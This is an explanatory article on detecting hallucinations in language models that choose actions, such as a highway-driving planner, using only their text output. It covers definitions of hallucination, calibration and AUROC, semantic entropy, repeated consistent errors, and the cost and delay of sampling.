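# Detecting hallucinations and judging trust in language models that make decisions, without access to their internals

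## What counts as a hallucination when a model acts, and what an outsider can see

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from the text before it. Engineers first used these models mostly to answer questions and write prose. They now also use them to choose actions, such as a manoeuvre for a car, a route for a robot or the next click on a web page, which other software then carries out. A language model in this role is a planner, and it outputs an action or a sequence of actions.

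A planner can produce fluent text and a plausible reason for an action that is wrong, which makes the error hard for people to catch. Researchers call such output a hallucination, a term borrowed from question answering, where it usually means a fabricated fact. Hallucination detection aims to recognise these outputs, preferably before the action takes effect.

Many users of a planner can see only its text, because the company that runs the model does not share anything else. They can still estimate how far to trust a decision by asking the same question several times, asking the model how sure it is, checking the answer with other software, or studying how the planner did in earlier tests. The quality of the estimate depends on what they count as a failure and how much of the model's output they can see.

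### A highway driver with five actions

In one example, a language model chooses actions for a car on a three-lane highway. Every second, a program turns the car's sensor readings into a paragraph that gives the car's lane and speed and the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. The model receives this paragraph, writes a sentence or two of reasoning, and ends with one of five actions: merge left, merge right, idle (hold lane and speed), accelerate, or decelerate. A conventional controller then steers and brakes accordingly. The person responsible for the car sees the reasoning and the action.

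Researchers have built drivers much like this one. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), a survey in ACM Computing Surveys, describes one called DiLu. DiLu looks up similar situations in a memory of past drives and adds them to the prompt. The language model then reasons step by step, and a separate decoder turns its text into a discrete action, such as "idle" or "accelerate", in a driving simulator. DiLu's developers reported that hallucinations remained even with the step-by-step reasoning. The same group had earlier shown traffic images to GPT-4V, a model that accepts pictures. It had trouble identifying the state of traffic lights until the image was zoomed in on the light, and it added unrequested details about other road users, some of them false.

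### A broad definition

Definitions from question answering turn on facts, and they do not carry over well, since "accelerate" is neither true nor false. Robotics researchers had meanwhile applied the word to quite different things, among them attempts to grasp objects that do not exist, incoherent reasons for an action, and high confidence in an unreasonable plan. From this material Chakraborty and colleagues distil four characteristics:

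- Compliance: the output meets hard constraints, which nobody may trade away. The driver may not merge left out of the leftmost lane.
- Desirability: the output attempts to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function measures. The driver should make progress and keep its distance.
- Relevancy: the content stays within a defined set of topics. Remarks on the restaurants at the next exit fall outside it.
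- Plausibility: the phrasing resembles that of normal outputs for the task, in the judgement of some critic function.

A hallucination is then an output that conflicts with constraints, deviates from desired behaviour in actual deployment or is irrelevant to the task, and that could still pass as plausible. This definition is a template more than a finished test, because the developer has to supply the constraints, the reward and the critic, and may leave out some of these characteristics. For control tasks, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest a hard constraint that the action must be possible to perform. For planning, they suggest that the desired behaviour is a plan that maximises expected return, which is the average reward over possible outcomes.

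When a model chooses from a menu of five actions, every option is well phrased and on topic. Two of the four characteristics, plausibility and relevancy, can therefore only help detect problems in the reasoning before the choice. Judging the action itself depends on the constraints and the reward.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the car is already in the leftmost lane and the planner outputs "merge left". This action breaks a hard constraint because there is no lane to merge into, and hardly anyone would object to calling it a hallucination.

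Suppose a slow truck is 30 metres ahead and the model answers "accelerate". The action is feasible because the car can do it, but it ends in a crash. It is a hallucination whether the developer specified a minimum gap, which the action violates, or only a penalty for small gaps, which gives the action a bad score.

The definition gives an awkward result when a sensor misses a motorcycle in the left lane. The paragraph given to the planner describes the lane as empty, so the planner merges left and the car hits the motorcycle. The planner chose well given the text it received. But Chakraborty and colleagues define hallucination by behaviour in actual deployment, where the merge broke the rule against collisions. Taken literally, their definition makes the merge a hallucination, even though the fault lies in the sensor.

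Finally, suppose the description is accurate and the right lane is empty. The planner merges right, but a car from the entry ramp cuts into the same gap without signalling, and they crash. If the desired behaviour is to maximise expected return, the merge was still correct despite the crash. If the developer makes "no collisions" a hard constraint and checks it against the outcome, the same merge is a hallucination.

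Almost any decision can seem plausible, so nearly every bad one can count as a hallucination. The term then comes close to meaning "failure", and detecting hallucinations comes close to predicting failures. It is fair to question whether a separate term is still useful.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for language models that act step by step, uses a narrower definition. It counts an action as hallucinated only when the action is unfaithful to part of the model's input: the task instructions, the history of earlier actions and their results, or the current observations. Hallucinated actions are then a subset of wrong actions. Other wrong actions come from missing domain knowledge, faulty logic, or a context window too short to hold the relevant history.

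One of their cases contains both kinds of error. An agent in a simulated company has to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's but issues a malformed click command, so its observations still show Mike's chat. It then carries on as though the switch had worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first error to poor knowledge of the interface and count only the second as a hallucination.

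On this narrower reading, the motorcycle and entry ramp cases are not hallucinations, because the planner's action fitted its observations. The impossible lane change still counts as one, provided the description included which lane the car was in. The truck case depends on the planner's reasoning, because the final word is "accelerate" either way. If the reasoning contains "the road ahead is clear", it contradicts the description and counts as a hallucination. If it mentions the truck at 30 metres but gets the closing speed wrong, the action is a mistake but not a hallucination.

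That distinction is useful because the repairs differ. Zhang and colleagues warn that further training or added external knowledge may even make faithfulness worse, by encouraging models to rely on prior knowledge over the context. However, an outsider can observe a crash but must infer the cause of an action from the written reasoning, which need not be what produced the action. The narrow definition also excludes less than it appears to. It counts violating the task objective as unfaithfulness to instructions, so if the instructions include "drive safely", the truck case is a hallucination whatever its cause.

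For a user who has only outputs, the workable definition of "hallucination" is therefore the broad one: a plausible-sounding output that breaks a constraint, departs from desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task. This definition makes the cause of an error harder to diagnose, because a detector that does well by it may be responding to bad sensors or dense traffic as much as to anything about the model.

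### White, grey and black boxes

A language model responds to a prompt by producing tokens, a probability for each token, and activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network. Chakraborty and colleagues sort detection methods by how much of this they need. White-box methods use all of it, grey-box methods need the token probabilities, and black-box methods use only the generated text.

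Token probabilities combine in a simple way. The log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

log p(output | prompt) = Σ log p(token *i* | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the driver's next token is "merge" with probability 0.55 and "idle" with probability 0.40, and that after "merge" comes "left" with probability 0.90. Then "merge left" has probability 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50, not far above the 0.40 for "idle". A grey-box observer can see that the choice was close, but a black-box observer sees only "merge left", just as they would if its probability had been 0.99.

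These probabilities don't directly measure trustworthiness. A long sentence gets a low probability because the probabilities of all its tokens are multiplied together, and a rare word lowers it further, whether or not the sentence is right. This is less of a problem when the model chooses from a menu of short actions than when it writes free text.

Researchers agree more on these levels than on what to call them. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, use the log-probabilities of a few top candidates per token and call the interfaces that supply them "black-box". Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, feed the 20 highest log-probabilities at each token to a small neural network and call their detector "grey-box". An earlier abstract of *HALT* distinguished the method from both white-box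 and black-box approaches. A 2026 survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, classifies token probabilities as "white-box signals". Because a "black-box" detector may therefore need token probabilities, it helps to check whether it can run on text alone, which determines whether a user of a given commercial model can run it.

### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

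Shapiro and colleagues write that most modern interfaces return the top log-probabilities, but this is no longer true for the strongest commercial models. Where log-probabilities are available, a grey-box user can see most of the probability distribution. Across 12 models, the 20 most likely tokens covered between 95 and 99.7 percent of the total probability.

As of late 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the token-probability parameters from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presents as its most intelligent model, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, so their users cannot get token probabilities. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI's API reference still lists log-probabilities of the output text as an option. With these models,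 developers must choose between reasoning and probabilities. The same instruction also rules out the temperature parameter, which controls how random the choice of tokens is and matters to anyone who wants to sample the planner repeatedly.

The reasoning is no easier to access. OpenAI's reference describes an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens, which an application can send back in its next request but cannot read. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, written by a different model from the one they are using, but it is off by default on recent models. Several of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5, may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

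In the highway driving example, a sentence such as "the left lane is clear, so I merge" may be a second model's summary of a much longer text. The summary is still evidence about whether the planner took the motorcycle into account, but it is weaker evidence than the full text would be. The narrow definition of hallucination depends on this kind of evidence about what the planner took into account.

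Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machines has white-box access and avoids these limits. Everyone else has a partial workaround. For most of their tests, Shapiro and colleagues took finished responses from mixed sources, fed them through an open model, Llama 3.1-8B, and recorded the probabilities that Llama assigned to each token. This method needs only the text of the response. It measures how improbable the text is under Llama, which may differ from how close the decision was for the planner. The detectors were also specific to the model that supplied the probabilities, and one trained on Llama's did much worse on those from Qwen 2.5-7B. Users of the leading models still ordinarily have only black-box access to the planner itself, and that is a sensible default assumption when judging methods.

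### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove, and uncertainty that it would not

A planner can be unsure for two reasons. The first is that it may lack knowledge, such as how a loaded truck brakes on a wet road. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data or computation can in principle reduce it. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which concerns outcomes that no amount of study can predict, such as whether the driver on the entry ramp will cut across in the next second.

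Lin and colleagues give the standard way to separate them. Imagine a whole population of models, all compatible with the training data, each with its own forecast. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a forecast is; a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Then

H(average forecast) = average of H(each forecast) + disagreement between the models

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second, which mathematicians call mutual information, is the epistemic part. Let the question be whether a gap in the left lane will stay open. If every model in the population puts the chance at 50 percent, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models are certain that the gap will stay open and half are certain that it will close, the average forecast is again 50 percent and the total again 1 bit, but now all of it is epistemic. From the average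 alone the two situations look identical.

If an instruction is ambiguous, the planner should ask what the user meant. If a fact is missing, it should look the fact up or hand the decision over. Neither helps in the coin-like version of the gap, where the car should probably keep its lane. A single risk score does not show which of these cases applies.

A deployed language model is a single model, not a population. Lin and colleagues point out that applying the formula to it makes the disagreement term zero by construction, so everything the model does not know is counted as inherent randomness. White-box researchers have had some success in distinguishing lack of knowledge from inherent randomness. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers on a model's activations separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could, so the activations hold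 information that the output probabilities lack. Outsiders can use a cruder method and vary the input. If the driver's choice wavers, one can add the missing detail ("the gap is 40 metres and closing"), and if the choice then settles, the description was ambiguous.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also less clear when a model acts in the world. When a noisy distance reading arrives, the car can't reduce the uncertainty in it, but it can take another reading a tenth of a second later. Whether the uncertainty counts as reducible then depends on whether the car has time for a second reading.

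### Ranking failures, and getting the numbers right

Every black-box method produces a score for each decision. Suppose a detector has given each of ten decisions by the driver a risk score that is meant to be the probability of failure. The numbers are invented, and the four failures are the four hard cases.

| Decision | Action | Risk score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | accelerate (truck ahead) | 0.19 | failure |
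| 2 | merge left (no such lane) | 0.17 | failure |
| 3 | merge left (unseen motorcycle) | 0.16 | failure |
| 4 | decelerate | 0.14 | success |
| 5 | merge right (car from the ramp) | 0.12 | failure |
| 6 | accelerate | 0.08 | success |
| 7 | merge left | 0.06 | success |
| 8 | idle | 0.04 | success |
| 9 | idle | 0.03 | success |
| 10 | decelerate | 0.01 | success |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks failures above successes, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The detector's score ranks every pair correctly except decision 5 against decision 4, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. That is an excellent result by this measure,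 since guessing gives 0.5.

Acting on a score requires a threshold. An alarm at 0.10 or above catches all four failures but also flags decision 4, which was harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 1 in 6, or 17 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.15 reduces the rate to zero but misses decision 5. If a planner makes a decision every second and nearly all of them are harmless, even a 1 percent false positive rate means about 36 false alarms an hour.

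Suppose the operator takes the scores at face value and has the system hand over to the human when the risk exceeds 50 percent. The rule never triggers, so all four failures go through. The scores average 0.10, but 40 percent of the decisions failed. The detector lacks calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it were calibrated, one in five decisions with a score of 0.2 would fail.

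Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. One sorts the decisions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the failure rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions. With bins 0.1 wide, decisions 1 to 5 share a bin, with an average score of 0.156 and a failure rate of 0.8, a gap of 0.644. Decisions 6 to 10 average 0.044 with no failures, a gap of 0.044. Each bin holds half the decisions, so the ECE is the mean of the two gaps, 0.344. With bins 0.2 wide, all ten decisions fall in one bin and the ECE is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, although the detector is the same. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can reverse the ranking of methods in published comparisons.

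A detector can also have a low ECE without being useful. One that gives every decision a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on these ten decisions, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't distinguish between decisions. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), reflects both calibration and ranking and needs no bins. A lower Brier score is better, but the useless constant detector gets 0.24 and the detector that ranks well gets 0.286.

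But bad calibration is often easier to fix than bad discrimination. Multiplying every score in the table by four leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 23/24, while the average risk rises to 0.40 and the Brier score falls to 0.108. The 50 percent rule now flags decisions 1 to 4. The ECE also improves, to 0.18 with the wide bins but only to 0.29 with the narrow ones, where most bins now hold a single decision and the measure is mostly noise. Finding the factor of four requires past decisions with known outcomes. No such rescaling can make the constant 0.4 rank the decisions. I therefore think it is worse to give up discrimination than calibration, though calibration matters most to users who have no record of past failures to correct the scores with.

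Both measures depend on how failure is defined. Under the narrow definition, only two of the same ten decisions count as failures, the impossible lane change and the truck (assuming the reasoning ignored the truck). The AUROC rises to 1 because these two rank above the other eight. The false positive rate at the 0.10 threshold also rises, from 1 in 6 to 3 in 8, because the alarms for the motorcycle and the ramp are now false. Two papers can therefore report different figures for equally good detectors just because they label failures differently.

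Scores can also differ because the test cases differ. Shapiro and colleagues checked whether their detector was just responding to the length of a response, a common confound. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.56 on their test set, against 0.72 for the detector, so length was not the main factor. On outside data, the same detector reached 0.90 on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions), 0.65 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.59 on XSUM (news summaries). SelfCheckGPT, a black-box method that compares repeated answers, scored 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68 on the same three datasets, according to an earlier paper. The detector's access to token probabilities helped a great deal on SQuAD but gave no advantage on the other two. All three datasets test answers or summaries, not actions.

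## Disagreement between repeated answers

Anyone who sees only a planner's text can still ask it the same question again. If the highway driver gets the same description five times and answers "decelerate" every time, that seems a reason to trust the answer, and five different actions seem a reason not to. This inference assumes that a model repeats answers it has learned but gives a different answer each time it makes one up.

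In simple cases the premise follows from how models pick tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of the probability to "footballer", because its training text mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, picks one at random, and will probably pick another if asked again. Repeated sampling therefore lets a black-box observer roughly estimate the probabilities that a grey-box observer can read directly.

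### Checking one text against twenty others

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a long answer by how poorly 20 other answers to the same prompt support it. The model writes the main answer first, at temperature 0, where it almost always picks the most likely token, and then writes the other 20 at temperature 1.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to measure support, and two did best. One uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. The other prompts a language model to classify whether the sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Both average their scores over the samples, so with the second method, a sentence that gets "no" for 15 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other 5 scores 0.75.

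GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, finding some inaccuracy in 73 percent. The test scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most flagged sentences are wrong and few wrong sentences are missed. Guessing scores 73 here because so many sentences were wrong. The yes-or-no variant scored 93 and the classifier 92.5, both using only sampled answers. Simple likelihood measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require grey-box access, scored lower, between 83 and 88.

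The same experiment also tested the workaround of running finished text through an open model and using that model's probabilities. With LLaMA-30B as the open model, the likelihood measures scored 74 and 75, barely above guessing, and the entropy measures scored 81. With black-box access, sampling the original model again worked better than using another model's probabilities. However, GPT-3 got nearly three in four sentences wrong, and a current planner errs far less often, so these results may not carry over.

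### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 (in natural-log units). Grouping them by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is.

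Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A small language-inference model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

On short answers, the grouping matched human labels in 92.7 percent of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in 95.5 percent on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The number of groups alone also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question right, and 3.89 when it got the question wrong. This count reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy.

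Step 3 needs token probabilities, so the original method is grey-box. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) adds a black-box version, called discrete semantic entropy, that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. It performed about as well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, the original method averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy over exact wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

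Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

### Five sampled actions

Grouping is trivial for the highway driver because it chooses from a menu, and two answers match when they name the same action. Suppose a slow truck is ahead and the operator samples the planner five times. With *p* as the share of samples that choose each action,

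normalised entropy = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 5

Dividing by log 5, the largest possible value for five actions, puts the score between 0 and 1. An action that appears in no sample adds zero to the score.

If all five samples are "decelerate", the counts are 5-0-0-0-0 and the score is 0. If three are "decelerate", one is "merge left" and one is "merge right", the counts are 3-1-1-0-0. The entropy is then 0.6 × 0.737 + 2 × 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.37 bits, and dividing it by the maximum of 2.32 bits gives a score of about 0.59.

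| Counts | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 5-0-0-0-0 | 0 |
| 4-1-0-0-0 | 0.31 |
| 3-2-0-0-0 | 0.42 |
| 3-1-1-0-0 | 0.59 |
| 2-2-1-0-0 | 0.66 |
| 2-1-1-1-0 | 0.83 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 1 |

Five samples can produce only these seven scores, which limits the alarm rates an operator can set. An operator who wants a rate in between has to draw more samples. Small samples also make planners look too certain. Take a planner that chooses "decelerate" with probability 0.8 and "merge left" with probability 0.2. Its true normalised entropy is 0.31, but the average score from five samples is 0.24. In a third of cases, all five samples agree and the score is 0. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, cites a 2026 finding that small samples also make semantic entropy too low, together with an estimator that corrects this bias by allowing for meanings the samples missed.

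### When two plans count as the same

A planner that writes a route or a list of steps doesn't choose from a fixed set of options, so someone must decide when two plans match. The main difficulty is order. "Slow down, then merge right" and "merge right, then slow down" contain the same steps, but with a van alongside, only the plan that slows down first may be safe. "Signal, check the mirror, merge" and "check the mirror, signal, merge" also differ in order, but for most purposes they are the same plan. A general language-inference model has no information about which steps depend on which.

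Farquhar and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in biographies by GPT-4. When they regenerated a sentence, the model might write about family one time and profession the next, which looked like disagreement although only the order of the facts had changed. They therefore split each biography into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. A developer could treat a plan the same way, with questions such as "Which lane does the car end in?" and "Does it brake before it changes lane?" But this method would miss the difference in order unless somebody included the question about braking, so the developer still has to know which orderings matter.

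Differences in detail also cause false disagreement. When asked about the launch of a television service, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The method grouped these separately and flagged a confabulation. It would also separate "merge right" from "merge right behind the blue van", because the longer plan entails the shorter one but not the reverse.

Sameness is also not always transitive. The grouping algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each group, which is valid if all the answers in the group mean the same. For example, three plans might start braking at 60, 50 and 40 metres from the truck, where a difference of 10 metres is negligible but 20 is not. If the 50-metre plan comes first, all three go into one group and the entropy is zero, but if the 60-metre plan comes first, the 40-metre plan gets its own group. The entropy therefore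 depends on the order in which the plans were sampled.

If a car's planner replans every second, the operator can compare just the first action of each plan instead of the whole plan. This ignores disagreement about later steps, which is acceptable as long as the first action doesn't commit the car to those later steps.

### Disagreement without error

Suppose the truck ahead is slow, the left lane is empty, and both "decelerate" and "merge left" are safe. If three samples choose one action and two choose the other, the score is 0.42, well above zero, although either action is acceptable.

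Semantic entropy cannot distinguish between a question with several good answers and one where the model has no basis for choosing, because the model's output distribution spreads out in both cases. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, computed from the output distribution of one given model.

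Repeated answers can disagree even when the model is right. Most factual questions have one right answer, yet correctly answered TriviaQA questions still produced almost two distinct meanings per ten samples. A model that makes driving decisions often has two or three acceptable actions, so more of its disagreement is probably harmless.

An operator who has a cost function can group actions by consequence. If "decelerate" and "merge left" score nearly the same, they go in one group and the entropy falls to zero. Without a cost function, the operator has to raise the alarm threshold and miss some errors. Harmless disagreement can also become harmful over time. A planner that rates two lanes equally may choose left one second and right the next, which makes the car weave even though each choice was fine on its own.

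### Agreement without truth

In the motorcycle case from the first section, the description shows an empty lane, so every sample is likely to be "merge left". The entropy is then zero, even though the car crashes. More samples would not help, because each one starts from the same wrong description. This method also fails to detect the danger from the car that cuts in from the entry ramp. Both failures come from outside the model, but models also repeat their own errors.

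Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such self-consistent errors in question answering. They took the model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed in meaning. For each of four models, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, which were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is close to guessing or below it.

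The low figure follows almost from the definition. When all samples agree, the entropy is zero. No correct answer can score lower, so the error can at best tie with correct answers that were also unanimous. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

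Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how large this share is. They used three sets of factual questions and asked each question three times to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, write from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over many steps. When all three answers were wrong, they called the error a "Ghost" if at least two answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball.

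| Study | Repeated error means | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | all 16 answers agree | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Darshan and colleagues | at least 2 of 3 answers agree | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that sorting errors by agreement and then scoring them by disagreement is circular. As a control, they kept the sorting but based the score on differences in wording or meaning across the whole responses. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but stayed positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a stricter test on LLaDA, they used nine samples to sort the errors and nine others to score them. The gap remained on two datasets but nearly vanished on the third, PopQA. Their labelling also makes repeated answers look somewhat less useful for detecting errors than they are.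 A question with one right answer and two different wrong ones counts as correct, so some of the "correct" cases show as much disagreement as any error.

Ghosts made up 59 to 77 percent of the errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16 to 30 percent for Dream. These shares depend heavily on the matching rule. Requiring two-way entailment instead of overlapping words reduced LLaDA's share on PopQA from 65 to 20 percent. If the rule matters this much for short factual answers, it will matter at least as much for plans.

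A detector's overall AUROC depends largely on this mix of errors, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by that kind's share. On PopQA, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.52 on LLaDA's Ghosts and 0.92 on its other errors. Ghosts made up 65 percent of LLaDA's errors, so the overall AUROC was 0.66. Disagreement did worse on both kinds of error for Dream, at 0.44 and 0.80, but only 16 percent were Ghosts, so the overall AUROC was 0.74. An operator who compared only the overall figures would conclude that repetition works better on Dream. Similarly, if a new version of a planner makes fewer inconsistent errors, the detector's AUROC can fall even though the planner has improved.

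Nobody has established why some errors repeat. Darshan and colleagues tested whether the popularity of a question's subject predicts Ghosts and found no support for it. Some training methods could add to the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes one that samples several lines of reasoning for an unlabelled question, computes the normalised entropy of the resulting answers, and trains the model on the majority answer when the entropy is low. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so this method would train the model on the error.

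When one model repeats an error, other models tend not to repeat it. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, which is a reason to ask a second model. Of the 347 cases where LLaDA and Dream both failed, only 67 were Ghosts for both.

### Varying the question instead of repeating it

If the exact wording of a question locks a model into an error, a different wording may release it. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, built a method called DiverseAgentEntropy on this idea. It remains black-box and uses only one model:

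1. The model writes several questions that need the same knowledge as the original. Some are paraphrases and others approach the subject from another side.
2. Five copies of the model, called agents, each answer one question, and each also arrives at an answer to the original.
3. The agents talk in pairs. Each sees the question and answer of an agent that disagrees with it, and keeps or revises its own answer. This continues until all agree, until nobody has changed for two rounds, or until a maximum number of rounds.
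4. The final answers get weights, and the method computes the entropy over them. An agent that changed its answer *r* times in *R* rounds gets a weight proportional to *R* − *r* + 1.

Suppose that after three rounds, three driving agents have chosen "decelerate" every time, while two have settled on "merge left" after changing their answers twice. The first three agents have weight 4 each and the other two have weight 2 each, so "decelerate" gets 12/16 = 0.75 instead of the 0.6 it would get from an unweighted count. The weighting lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.81 bits. In the stricter of the two versions Feng and colleagues tested, the system declines to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.97 bits, the entropy of a 0.6–0.4 split, so here it would decelerate.

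On five sets of questions combined, the method had an AUROC of 0.83 with Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy from five repeated answers. With Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.69. AUROC measures discrimination, although Feng and colleagues describe the result as better calibration. The largest gain was on FreshQA, a set of realistic questions, where Claude's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Letting Llama decline 8.4 percent of the questions also raised its accuracy on the rest to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for paraphrasing alone at the same rate of declining.

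These gains are modest, and the conversation between agents accounts for only part of them. When Claude answered five diverse questions without conversation, it declined 34 percent of the time. The method also misses some repeated errors. On 50 questions that the model definitely could not answer, the agents settled on "I don't know" in 54 percent of cases, failed to agree in 36 percent, and agreed on a wrong answer in 10 percent.

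For a driver, variants might list the vehicles in another order or ask which lanes will be free in three seconds. They could expose a planner that overlooks whatever comes last in the paragraph, but not a motorcycle that the paragraph omits. Automatic rewriting also adds errors, since about 5 percent of the generated questions did not require the original knowledge. If the same rate held for a driver with four variants per decision, nearly one decision in five would include at least one variant that tests different knowledge. Developers can also search for the changes that cause the most disagreement, but that belongs to testing before deployment.

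### Money and delay

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports a computing overhead of five to ten times for semantic entropy. Some methods need less computation because they predict semantic entropy from a single answer, but they require access to the model's internals. SelfCheckGPT's best variant needs even more computation than semantic entropy. Passages in its test had about eight sentences, and checking each sentence against 20 samples takes about 160 further calls, which Manakul and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical.

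Suppose one call to the driver's model costs a tenth of a cent. At one decision per second, an hour of driving costs $3.60 with one answer per decision and $18 with five. DiverseAgentEntropy with five agents and four rounds of conversation needs at least 25 calls per decision, or at least $90 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the variants.

Delay is the harder limit. The operator can send five identical requests at once, but can't compute the score until the slowest reply arrives. If one call in ten takes longer than a second, at least one of the five will be that slow 41 percent of the time. Rounds of conversation can't run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. At 0.8 seconds per step, an opening answer and four rounds take 4 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 120 metres. Even for question answering, Tan and colleagues call as few as 10 to 20 extra generations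 impractical for real-time use.

Fewer samples save time but give a noisier score. Darshan and colleagues compared single sets of three samples with sets of 18 on LLaDA. With three, the share of the most common answer was off by 0.14 on average, and about one error in five changed category between Ghost and Flickering. A driving system might therefore take five samples for decisions that are hard to undo, such as a lane change, and act on one answer when the proposal is to hold lane and speed ("idle"). Most decisions would then need only one sample, but an unjustified "idle" would go unchecked.

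### Reasoning models

Nearly all of these experiments used models that answer directly. The strongest models in 2026 reason at length before answering, which makes each sample slower and more expensive. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models also cannot set the temperature. That may matter because Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to show uncertainty but still accurate. Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, found their method less sensitive to such details.

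Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They compared agreement between samples with the confidence that the model states when asked. Agreement was initially worse than stated confidence at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and was still worse at moderate numbers of samples. Combining the two signals with only two samples raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used many more samples. Adding samples beyond two brought smaller gains.

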